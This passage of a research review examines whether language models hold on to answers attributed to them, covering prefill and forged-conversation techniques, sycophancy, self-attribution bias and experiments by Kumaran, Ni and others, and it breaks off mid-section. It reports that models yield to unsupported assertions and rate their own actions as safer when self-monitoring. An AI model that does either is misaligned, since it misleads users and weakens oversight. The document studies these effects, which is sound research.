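# Do language models defend an answer more when it is attributed to them?

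## What it means for an answer to be a model's own

When a user disputes a language model's answer, the model sometimes abandons it immediately and sometimes keeps it. It may keep the answer because it is confident in the content, because the conversation presents the answer as its own, or because the answer's text is in the conversation and the model tends to repeat what it reads. Researchers try to separate these causes by keeping the answer the same and changing only who appears to have written it. Their results conflict, partly because "the model's own answer" can mean several different things.

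The same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, can come from different sources. When a user asks for the sum, the answer 3 may appear in a reply under the model's name. The user may instead give that answer in the same message as the question, before the model has replied, or report that another language model gave it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses this sum to compare an error in the model's reply with the same error in the user's message. The sum is deliberately easy. If a model corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own reply, the difference can't be because it doesn't know the right answer.

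### How a model learns what it answered before

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for language models, explains that all such models continue a sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), whether or not they have had chat training. A chat template turns a conversation into a single sequence by putting a marker before each message to show whose it is, usually the user's or the assistant's, and another marker where the message ends. According to the guide, the software gets a reply by adding the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Whether a stretch of text is the model's turn or the user's depends on which marker it follows. Many formats also have a system message for the operator's instructions.

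A person can remember giving an answer, but a model can normally only read its earlier answer in an assistant message in the conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, which means a developer sends the whole conversation again with every request, including the model's past replies. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation between requests, but the model still works from the same information. Software often saves the model's intermediate calculations on earlier text to avoid repeating them. These depend only on the text and its place in the sequence, so they don't give the model a private memory of having written it.

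That record is easy to forge. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. A prefilled response is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn so that it looks like the model's own output. The practice began as a convenience. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers write the first words of a response and have the model continue from there, to skip preambles or force a format. Hugging Face's library does this by leaving off the marker that would end the last message.

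Experimenters use the same technique to make a model appear to have expressed a view. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this, using the example of a model that normally prefers indie games to blockbusters. Experimenters can write part of the model's reasoning and break off mid-sentence. They can write the opening of its visible answer, about 25 words in praise of blockbusters. Or they can invent a complete earlier reply in favour of blockbusters, have the user acknowledge it, and then ask for one final answer. An invented earlier reply gives the model a new turn in which to reconsider, while a half-written reply leaves it in the middle of a sentence that someone else began.

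Some models don't let outsiders write the start of a reply. Tsui worked mostly with open models because most closed ones did not allow it, and Agno's *append trailing user message*, a documentation page for agent-building software, lists Claude 4.6 and later among the models that don't accept it. Outsiders can still invent a finished earlier turn for those models.

### Three senses of "own"

An answer can be a model's own because the prompt explicitly attributes it to the model ("you answered 3 earlier"), because it appears in the model's turn, or because the model generated it. In an ordinary chat, the model generates the answer in its own turn, and nobody needs to state who wrote it. In an experiment, a researcher can vary these conditions separately. For example, they can copy a model's real answer into the user's turn and credit it to a stranger. They can also put an invented reply in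 the model's turn, and even add a sentence below it denying that the reply is the model's.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an answer's attribution from its actual origin. Attribution is whatever the prompt conveys about who produced the answer. It is explicit when the prompt states it and implicit when it follows from the turn where the answer appears. To describe origin, the paper calls text on-policy when the model being tested wrote it and off-policy when another model or a person did.

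An answer's actual origin can matter even if the model has only the text to go by, because the text can contain evidence of who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point to surprise, which measures how improbable each token was under the model's own predictions just before it appeared. A model's own output consists mostly of tokens that were probable under those predictions, whereas another author's wording repeatedly departs from what the model would have written. Self-generated text can therefore differ from a good forgery even when both appear in the same place under the same marker.

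We can call an answer a model's own without deciding whether the model has a self in any richer sense. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets subjective experience aside and defines a functional self as an ability to tell which information belongs to the model's own role and which has some other source. The conversation assigns that role, and someone else may have written the words attributed to it.

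### Four behaviours that look alike

"Defending an answer" is a loose description, and studies that seem to disagree about it have sometimes measured different things.

The simplest way for a model to defend an answer is to keep it when challenged. The model answers, someone objects, and the model answers again. The change-of-mind rate is the share of trials in which the final answer differs from the first.

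A model adopts a position if it comes to favour one it did not favour at first, after the prompt presents that position and attributes it to someone. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) counts a model as committed only when it gives the prompt's position more probability than the one it initially preferred. The model persists if it still favours the prompt's position after a counterargument. A model can readily adopt a position and then readily abandon it, so neither rate can be inferred from the other.

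The word "defend" fits badly when a model fails to correct an error, because no one has objected to its answer. In the example of the sum, the model's turn contains "The answer is 3", and the model either goes on to fix it or ends its reply. Tsui calls the proportional loss in correction when an error is in the model's turn instead of the user's the "self-correction blind spot". A model that stops after a complete sentence may only be treating the reply as finished, since no one has asked it to look again.

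Finally, a model can rate an answer favourably. Khullar and colleagues consider agents that review their own code or judge whether their own next action is safe. They define self-attribution bias as a tendency to judge an action more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it. They distinguish this from self-preference, the tendency to pick one's own output from among several. A stronger model may prefer its own answers because they really are better, but quality cannot explain why the same code gets a different score when it is attributed to the model. A favourable rating also doesn't imply that the model will defend the answer, since it could give its code nine out of ten and still rewrite it at the first complaint.

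### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the opposite of holding on to an answer too long. It means giving way to another party's view without adequate reason, and the main difficulty is deciding which reasons are adequate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines the fault as the displacement of independent judgment. By that definition, a model can be sycophantic without saying anything false, for instance by praising a plan without grounds, but it is not sycophantic when it changes its view in response to new evidence. For questions with a known answer, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model drops a correct answer although the user has offered no new information, from rational updating, where it replaces a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

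Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available at the time rather than by whether it matches the answer key. The model has no access to the key, and a reliable source can be wrong or a baseless assertion right. The researchers also doubt that sycophancy is mainly a wish to please. They use the term in-context updating for the way models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information supplied during a conversation. On their account, sycophancy is the case where a user's bare assertion gets more weight than it deserves.

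Sycophancy complicates any comparison between "your answer" and "the user's answer". If a model defends an answer more because it takes the answer to be its own, crediting the same answer to the user removes that effect, but deference to the user gives the model a new reason to keep the answer. The two effects could cancel, and the comparison would then show no difference even though both were present. Crediting the answer to another model avoids this problem, though it raises the question of how reliable that other model is.

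### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation for a model defending an answer is that it is confident in the content. Suppose a question has two options, and an adviser who is right four times out of five contradicts the model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the odds on the model's answer by four. If the model began at 95 percent, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, or about 83 percent, and it should keep its answer. If it began at 60 percent, the same contradiction lowers the probability to about 27 percent, and it should switch. A model following this rule could therefore look stubborn or meek to an onlooker, depending on how confident it was at the start.

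According to the ownership explanation, a model is more reluctant to abandon an answer marked as its own, beyond the effect of its confidence in that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) borrow the term choice-supportive bias from research on people, where it means being more confident in an option, and less willing to leave it, because one has chosen it. Usually, a model should not give an answer extra weight just because it gave that answer earlier, since the answer came from the same knowledge it is consulting now. But Kumaran and colleagues point out that a visible answer can serve as a proxy for the evidence behind it. If the model reached the answer by a long calculation and only the result remains in the conversation, some trust in the result is sensible, so an ownership effect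 is not automatically irrational.

The remaining explanation is that any answer in the context makes the model more likely to repeat it, whoever gave it. Kumaran and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation. The model may copy the visible answer without going back to the question, or information in the prompt may outweigh what the model learned in training. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) distinguishes what a user's message does (ask again, agree, object) from the answer it may contain. "I think that's wrong" and "No, it's 3" both challenge the model, but only the second puts a rival answer in the context.

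The explanations make different predictions once a researcher can hide an answer as well as relabel it.

| Explanation | If the model's first answer is hidden from it | If the answer stays visible and only its apparent author changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the content | Little change, because the model tends to reach the same answer again | No change |
| Ownership | The model leaves the answer more often | The model leaves the answer more often when it appears to be someone else's |
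| Text in the context | The model leaves the answer more often | No change |

Hiding the answer removes both ownership and the influence of the answer's text, so it cannot separate their effects. Changing only who the answer is attributed to isolates ownership, but if this makes no difference, confidence and the text both remain possible explanations. A model might well show some effect of all three.

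Relabelling a sentence without changing anything else is also harder than the table suggests. Moving it from the user's turn to the model's changes its apparent author, its place in the sequence, and the kind of text that would naturally come next. Tsui therefore limits his claims to conversational role rather than authorship. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, notes a related problem with showing a model its earlier worked answer, which supplies ownership, the answer and the argument for it all at once.

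### Why flip rates do not settle the matter

Comparing how often a model abandons its own answers with how often it abandons other people's is not enough to show that it is attached to its own. For example, a model with no such attachment could still drop 32 percent of its own answers and 50 percent of those that an experimenter has planted at random.

A model's own answers are mostly ones it was likely to give, so they would survive better than planted answers under any label. For example, a model might answer a two-option question with A 80 percent of the time and B the rest. Suppose it then answers again, ignoring its first answer, which *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) calls a memoryless redraw. It switches 20 percent of the time if its first answer was A and 80 percent if it was B. Because A comes first four times as often, the average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or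 32 percent. If an experimenter instead plants A and B equally often as the first answer, the redraw differs from the planted answer half the time. More generally, a model that gives its favoured option with probability *p* leaves its own answers at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*) and randomly planted ones at a rate of one half. The gap is (2*p* − 1)²/2, which widens as *p* rises.

Huang and Zhang address part of this problem by replaying the same conversation without the challenge and subtracting the flips that happen anyway. This removes the flips that come from redrawing the answer, but not the effect of differences in confidence. As the Bayesian example showed, the same objection should overturn an answer held at 60 percent but not one held at 95 percent. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that, when models are compared, one that gives its answer a higher probability could be less likely to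 change it in response to any contradicting claim, whoever makes it. Huang and Zhang also stress that flip rates count a corrected mistake and an abandoned correct answer as the same event.

A fair test therefore has to compare the same answer under different labels, or at least answers to which the model gave equal probability before anyone objected. That requires measuring initial confidence, the probability a model gives its first answer before any challenge or reminder. This is difficult with people, because asking how sure they are leaves them with a memory of both the choice and the rating. Kumaran and colleagues could read the probabilities of the options directly from a language model's output and then start the next exchange without the answer.

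## Showing or hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked models the same question twice, either showing or hiding the first answer the second time. They used this one task to test confidence, ownership and the influence of visible text. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 as "Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs", but the figures below come from the July 2025 preprint.

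### The two-turn task

Each question asks for the latitude of a city and gives two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model has to reply "My answer is:" followed by a or b. The wrong option is 50 percent above or below the true latitude, a gap the researchers chose so that the model would get about three-quarters of the questions right.

The second prompt repeats the whole exchange. In the shown condition, the model's turn contains its first answer, and the next user message refers to it. In the hidden condition, "xx" replaces the answer's letter, and the user message explains the replacement. In both conditions, the user message also includes advice said to come from another language model trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The advice agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or (in the neutral condition) has its own answer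 replaced by "xx". The model then gives a final answer and can change its first one. The researchers made up the advice, so they could test every question in all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions. The researchers also tested the larger Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and a DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, dating from early 2025 or before. The DeepSeek model could not use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2 percent) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7 percent), so the researchers did not analyze it further.

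### Measuring confidence without leaving a trace

To measure initial confidence, Kumaran and colleagues read off the scores the model gave to the letters a and b immediately after "My answer is:". They divided both scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which pulls extreme values towards the middle:

confidence in option *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ/τ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the raw score of option *i* and τ is the constant. For Gemma 3 12B, confidence matched accuracy best on 40,000 separate questions when τ was 3.3. If one letter's score exceeds the other's by 3.3, this correction lowers its probability from 96 percent to 73 percent. The researchers then measured the model's confidence in its first choice again in the second turn, whichever option it finally picked.

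Asking the model how sure it is would spoil the design, because the model would have to be shown its answer first. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings for a different purpose in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their prompt displayed the answer under the heading "Your previous answer". The ratings correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, with confidence read from the token probabilities.

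Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on the wording before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Those answers were open-ended, so the probability was split among many possible phrasings, and the problem should be smaller when a model chooses between two letters. Still, the second latitude prompt differs from the first, and that difference alone could change the measured confidence.

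In the hidden condition with neutral advice, the model gets no new information, so its confidence in its first choice should stay the same. Gemma 3 12B's confidence shifted by only 0.001 on average, but GPT-4o's fell by 0.154. For GPT-4o, some of the difference between the conditions may therefore come from the strange "xx" prompt lowering its confidence rather than the visible answer raising it.

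### What the visible answer changed

Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in 32.5 percent of trials when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1 percent when it could. These averages combine trials in which the adviser agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. When the answer was visible, the model changed its mind only when the adviser disagreed. It did so in 39.2 percent of those trials, compared with 85.0 percent when the answer was hidden. The averages also imply that, with the answer hidden and no advice, the model changed roughly one answer in eight. This is the ordinary variation from answering a question twice, and it disappeared when the model could see its first answer.

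Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers accounted for the advice. The other models moved in the same direction, though not equally:

| Model | Changed its mind under opposing advice, answer hidden | Same, answer shown | Shift in confidence with neutral advice, answer hidden | Same, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.001 | +0.210 |
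| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.079 | +0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.154 | +0.136 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. With neutral advice, seeing its first answer cut its change-of-mind rate from 35.2 percent to 0.7 percent. But with opposing advice, it gave up a visible answer almost as often as a hidden one. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which GPT-4o reacted so strongly to contradiction that seeing its answer could make little difference.

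A choice shown in the transcript can determine a model's later answers even when no answer is correct. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model must secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The model had made no choice until one appeared in the text, because every run up to that point had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. When the researchers let the model pick an option at random and added that pick to the history, the model later preferred the same option in about 99 percent of cases. Confidence in the content can't explain this, because no option was better than another, but either ownership of the pick or its presence in the text could.

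The term "choice-supportive bias" also covers other behaviour. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, studied agents that evaluate options after choosing among them, and found more bias when the agents perceived themselves to be in control. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) measures the bias partly by asking a model to recall which of the options it compared had a given feature. These results are weak evidence about whether models hold on to answers, because a model could misremember its choice as better than it was and still drop it at the first objection.

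### Confidence matters when the answer is out of sight

Gemma 3 12B tended to return to its first answer if it had been confident in it, even when that answer was hidden. With neutral advice, the change-of-mind rate fell almost linearly as initial confidence rose. The relationship also held across the whole experiment once the researchers accounted for advice and visibility. Confidence and visibility therefore each affected whether the model kept its first answer.

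*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares a model's immediate answer to a question with its answer after full written reasoning. Here too, when the immediate answer was wrong, the model often gave the same wrong answer again. Some apparent stubbornness is therefore just a model repeating a mistake because it is working from the same knowledge.

The latitude experiment shows only a correlation between confidence and changes of mind. In a later paper on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues manipulated confidence, though for a different decision, whether to answer a question or decline. They took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. The model declined 66.5 percent of the questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0 percent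 when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Most of the effect came from changes in the probabilities of the options rather than in how sure the model had to be before answering. This makes it plausible that confidence also drives changes of mind, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent intervention on the latitude task.

### How much a contradiction should count

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with the confidence given by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model has confidence 0.80 in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. If there are only two options, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24. The chance of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.14. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and it should keep its answer.

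With the answer hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribed. At that ratio, for example, a correct drop of 0.17 would become a drop of about 0.43, leaving confidence at 0.37, and the model would switch. The actual ratio varied with the starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy. When the advice agreed with the model's answer, confidence rose only about a tenth more than it should have. The average ratios for opposing advice were 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o.

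The model's switching points also show the overreaction. Under Bayes' rule, a model that is contradicted on a two-option question should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. For advisers of 50, 60 and 70 percent accuracy, it should therefore switch only when its confidence is below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. It did so for the 50 percent adviser even though the researchers had told it that 50 percent was random chance.

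The benchmark may well understate the overreaction, because it treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's, although the prompt described the two as trained on the same data. Shared mistakes would make switching harder to justify. With the same model confidence of 0.80 and adviser accuracy of 70 percent, both are right 56 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent. If they are instead both right 65 percent of the time, the model alone is right in 15 percent of cases and the adviser alone in 5 percent, so a disagreement should lower the model's confidence only to 0.75.

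Showing Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B their first answer made them stick to it more, but it also brought their confidence closer to the ideal under opposing advice, because it offset their overreaction to being contradicted. The 12B model's confidence ended 0.300 below the ideal with its answer hidden and 0.086 above it with the answer shown. For the 27B model, the figures were 0.338 below and 0.007 above.

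Newer models can do the arithmetic. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models an urn problem that stated the starting probability and the urns' contents, and in nine of ten configurations they combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. The latitude task, by contrast, states the adviser's accuracy but not the model's own confidence, so a model that solves the urn problem perfectly could still give contradicting advice too much weight.

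### Testing for copying

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model merely copies a visible answer. They used a task it always gets right, choosing which of two two-digit numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its real answer 8.8 percent of the time, whereas pure copying would have given the same rate for both. The result also counts against a very strong ownership effect, since the model usually dropped the planted answer even though it appeared in the model's turn like any other reply.

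However, the task is so easy that it can rule out only blind copying. The model may be uncertain on a latitude question, and a visible letter could then influence its answer without fully determining it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that whether a model catches a false record of its choice depends heavily on what it can check the record against. The researchers told fifteen models, without any pressure, that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Six models almost always caught the error. The others varied widely, and a model was more likely to accept the false record if its original preference had been weak. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5 percent of trials when its first reply included reasons, but in 51.7 percent when that reply gave only the choice.

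Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether written information outweighs what a model recalls from training. They used invented cities, named with four-letter strings, and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt so the model could look up the answers. The model changed its answer in 33.2 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was shown, a gap of 16.0 points, compared with 19.4 for real cities. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference from the original effect, but a figure caption describes the effect as significantly lower.

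Either way, a large effect remained, so the contrast between written and remembered information can't fully explain it. But even with this control, the two kinds of written information aren't equally easy to use. To answer from scratch, the model must find one city in a list of 400, while its earlier answer is a single letter just above the final question.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar effect in small coding models. Models that could see their failed program mostly edited it, while models asked to start afresh wrote programs that differed more from it and worked better. The study didn't vary whose program the models were told it was, so the text alone could explain the effect.

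### The same answer under another model's name

The 19-point advantage of a visible answer disappeared in the most important control for ownership, which attributed the answer to another model. The answering model changed the answer in 31.3 percent of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was shown, a difference that was not significant.

This is good evidence against the idea that any visible answer pulls the model towards it. If the text alone were responsible, the same letter should have kept some of its influence under another name. But the new prompt changed more than the name. The original user message begins by referring to "your original answer". The replacement, printed in the preprint's supplement, attributes the answer to "LLM 1", a model of similar size, and says its accuracy is unknown. The adviser becomes "LLM 2", still with a stated accuracy.

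The supplement prints only this second user message and mentions no change to the turn before it, so the answer probably stayed in the model's turn even though the message attributed it to another source. If so, the experiment shows that an explicit statement about an answer's source can override the turn in which the answer appears. If the researchers also moved the answer to a different turn, the result cannot show whether the wording or the move mattered.

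The remark about unknown accuracy is a bigger problem, because it gives the model a reason to ignore LLM 1 that is unrelated to ownership. Suppose a model with confidence 0.80 sees the same answer from an independent source that is right 75 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should rise to about 0.92. A source that might be no better than chance should raise it much less. If the model treats itself as fairly reliable and LLM 1 as unreliable, seeing the answer would raise its confidence only when the answer is labeled as its own. A cleaner control would have described LLM 1 as being as accurate as the answering model, or left accuracy out of both prompts.

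Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias arises from "a drive for self-consistency", and they point to a similar finding in people. Their other explanation, that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence behind it, involves no such drive. If the answer is a proxy, it should lose its influence when the model is told that a coin toss produced it, and another model's answer should gain influence when the first model is told that the other is just as accurate. A drive for self-consistency doesn't predict either change. The experiment didn't test for these changes, so it supports an effect of attribution but doesn't show that the model has a motive to be consistent.

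This behavior may not require a motive. Based on tests of nine models, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) proposes that language models estimate a belief's weight again from the text they are reading each time a question calls on that belief, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence behind it. On this account, the phrases "your original answer" and "accuracy unknown" in the latitude task would both affect how much weight the model gives the visible letter.

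### Attribution in other models

There appears to be no published replication of the latitude experiment on newer models. Related work suggests that its attribution effect may be weaker in them. *Beyond Sycophancy*, for instance, found that attributing a position to the model had a large effect in older models and a much smaller one in newer models.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested dozens of model versions and varied only the first line of the prompt, which attributed an answer to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Averaged over 40 versions, models rated an answer 0.105 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to them rather than to another model. Comparisons with unattributed answers suggest that about half of this small gap came from models giving lower ratings to answers attributed to another model.

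The same label did not make models keep wrong answers. In the main comparison, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer, whether it was labelled as their own or another model's. No difference could appear there, so a harder set of 60 public reasoning questions is more informative. On that set, after seeing a wrong answer, the original group of 18 versions reached the right one 0.11 percentage points more often when the wrong answer was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45. Two further groups showed differences of 1.48 and 0.21 points, also with intervals that included zero. If the models were attached to their own answers, these differences would have been negative. The only sign of attachment was that the original group did 1.43 points worse when the wrong answer was labelled as its own than when it was unattributed.

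Two differences between the experiments could explain the gap in their results. Gemma had to name a letter from memory, while a model can work out the answer to Satla and Nagaraj's questions from the prompt. Their label was also only a line of text, whereas Gemma's answer had the label and appeared in its own turn. Satla and Nagaraj suggest repeating their comparison with questions of graded difficulty to see whether the stated author matters more as the evidence becomes less decisive.

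## Replaying a worked answer as the model's own or as someone else's

In the latitude task, Gemma saw only a letter, without the reasoning behind it, so it had little to judge the answer by except who chose it. If a model can also read the steps that led to the answer, it can judge those steps, and the stated author may matter less. Before challenging a model, Ni replayed its recorded answers to it, presenting the same text either as the model's own or as another participant's.

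### What the model reads before the advice

Ni tested one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, and cut the options to four. The model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before naming a letter. Ni had already asked it each question seven times, shuffling the options. The main results come from 100 "boundary" questions that the model got right three to five times out of seven. The advice changed few answers on questions the model always got right.

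The model first answered each question without advice, and Ni recorded its reasoning and the letter it chose. A new conversation then repeated the question and placed one of seven "packages" before the advice. Four packages replayed the recorded answer, either in full or as the letter alone, and either in the model's turn or in the user's message, where it was attributed to another participant. Two were controls in the model's turn. One contained a worked solution for a different wrong option, and the other contained filler sentences such as "Let me look at this calmly." The last package was empty, so the model saw the question and the advice together.

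The advice comes from another participant, who names a letter and sometimes adds a paragraph of argument. Wrong advice always names the wrong option the model had favored most in earlier testing. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote true arguments for the correct options and false arguments for the wrong ones, with instructions to make the false arguments as persuasive as possible. For every package, Ni ran the same conversation again without the advice, the kind of control that Huang and Zhang also use.

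### The package effect

A package can change the error rate before anyone gives advice. Ni therefore measures how much the advice raises the error rate under each package and subtracts the rise that occurs when the package is empty:

package effect = (error with advice − error without advice, after the package) − (error with advice − error without advice, after nothing)

A negative package effect means that the package protects the answer. On boundary questions that the model had first answered correctly, its error rate after a full replay in its own turn was 1.9 percent with bare wrong advice and 2.1 percent without advice. Without the replay, the rates were 27.6 and 5.2 percent. The package effect is therefore (1.9 − 2.1) − (27.6 − 5.2), or about −22.6 percentage points.

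Ni's own figure for the package effect is −22.3. The four error rates include every output that the model finished, so each covers a slightly different set of questions. To calculate the package effect, Ni keeps only the combinations of question and option order that have a readable answer in all four conditions, takes the differences within each question and averages them.

The model had answered all these questions correctly, but the control rate is still 5.2 percent because the control repeats the plain prompt in a later run. The model's output can vary between runs even though it always picks the most probable token. Subtracting the control rate removes these spontaneous changes.

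| What the model reads before the advice | Error, no advice | Error, bare wrong advice | Error, wrong advice with a false argument | Package effect, bare advice | Package effect, false argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Full answer, model's turn | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% | −22.3 | −16.3 |
| Full answer, quoted from another participant | 0.0% | 1.0% | 16.1% | −22.2 | −15.8 |
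| Letter only, model's turn | 3.7% | 8.4% | 30.9% | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| Letter only, quoted from another participant | 0.0% | 10.5% | 40.3% | −9.4 (unresolved) | +2.5 (unresolved) |
| Worked solution for another wrong option, model's turn | 18.0% | 37.6% | 51.3% | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| Filler, model's turn | 6.9% | 24.4% | 46.8% | −4.8 | +4.5 |

The filler has the same layout as the replays in the model's turn, including a closing question about whether to keep or change the answer. Ni detected no protection from the filler, so the layout alone probably does not explain the protection that a real answer provides.

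The control with the wrong solution is also evidence against the idea that the model strongly favors whatever appears in its own turn. Qwen saw a complete argument for a wrong option, presented as its own earlier reply, and received no advice. It still ended on the correct option 82 percent of the time. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote that argument, so the control does not show how Qwen would treat its own mistakes.

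### Own and quoted solutions compared

Replaying the worked answer in full protected it about equally whether the text was presented as the model's own turn or as a quoted solution, so most of the protection did not depend on the attribution. Against a bare wrong note, the package effect was −22.3 points for the model's own turn and −22.2 for the quoted solution. Against a false argument, it was −16.3 and −15.8, respectively.

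A small ownership effect remains possible. In Ni's direct comparison, replaying the answer as the model's own turn protected it 0.6 points more against the bare note than replaying it as someone else's (95 percent interval from 3.0 points less to 3.7 points more). Against the false argument, it protected the answer 2.3 points less (95 percent interval from 9.2 points less to 4.0 points more). Ni concludes that the data do not rule out a difference of five points. Some outputs also hit the length limit before giving an answer. If all of these had favoured the model's own turn, its advantage against the bare note could have reached 12 points.

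Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked them and accepted the key for 79 of the 100 boundary questions. On those 79, the protection against a bare note fell to 14.6 points for the own replay and 15.4 for the quoted replay. Against a false argument, it fell to 9.9 and 12.7 points, and the interval for the own replay just included zero. The protection was still similar under both labels.

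Changing the label also changed the structure of the conversation. When the solution is replayed as the model's own, it appears as a separate model turn between two user messages, while the quoted solution appears in a single user message with the question and the advice. The quoted version still ended by asking about "your answer", although the model had not yet answered. Some of the model's tendency to keep the quoted answer could come from that wording, which implies that the solution is the model's own.

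The quoted solution was also the model's own writing, since Ni copied the recorded text word for word and changed only its label and position. If a model favors its own familiar phrasing, both versions would benefit. The result therefore concerns attribution and does not show whether a stranger's equally good solution would protect the answer as well.

### The cost when the first answer is wrong

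The same replay makes mistakes harder to correct. On boundary questions the model had first answered wrongly, a bare note naming the correct option led to the right answer 80.2 percent of the time when nothing came before the note. When the note followed a full replay of the wrong answer in the model's own turn, the rate was 23.3 percent.

Part of this gap exists even without the advice. When the model received no note, it reached the right answer in 21.4 percent of cases without the replay and 8.5 percent with it. After Ni subtracted these rates and compared matching questions, the replay still reduced the benefit of the bare note by about 40 points, with an interval from 15 to 64.

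Adding a true argument restored most of the corrections. The model reached the correct answer 71.4 percent of the time when the worked answer was replayed as its own, compared with 95.0 percent when nothing was replayed. After subtracting the corrections that happened without advice, the remaining loss was 7.2 points, with an interval that included zero. So the model could still abandon a worked answer in its own turn when given a reason to.

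These wrong answers give the experiment's clearest hint of an ownership effect. The bare note produced a correct answer 44.8 percent of the time after a replay that credited the wrong solution to another participant, and 23.3 percent after a replay that presented it as the model's own. Once the no-advice rates are subtracted, the quoted replay reduced the note's benefit by 31.6 points and the own replay by 40.3. But the intervals for these estimates overlap heavily, and with a true argument the order reversed, with reductions of 13.9 points for the quoted replay and 7.2 for the own replay. Ni reports no direct test of the labels on wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence for the effect, but they are a reason to run that test.

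### What the reasoning adds to the answer

The letter alone gave some protection when it appeared in the model's turn. Against a bare wrong note, Ni could not reliably distinguish its effect from that of the full replay. Against a false argument, the letter protected the answer 8.8 points less than the full replay did (interval 1.9 to 16.3). The full replay contains an argument but is also longer than the letter, so this comparison cannot show that the argument itself made the difference.

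Huang and Zhang came closer to separating the effect of argument from the effect of length. They used a small program that updates two counters, and asked whether one counter would be above or below a threshold after a given number of rounds. They could compute every round, so they were able to put a correct derivation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's turn. In other versions, the turn contained only the verdict, only the final value and the verdict, or the value and verdict with filler as long as the derivation. A user then stated the opposite view, said "I don't think your answer is right", or asked "Are you sure?"

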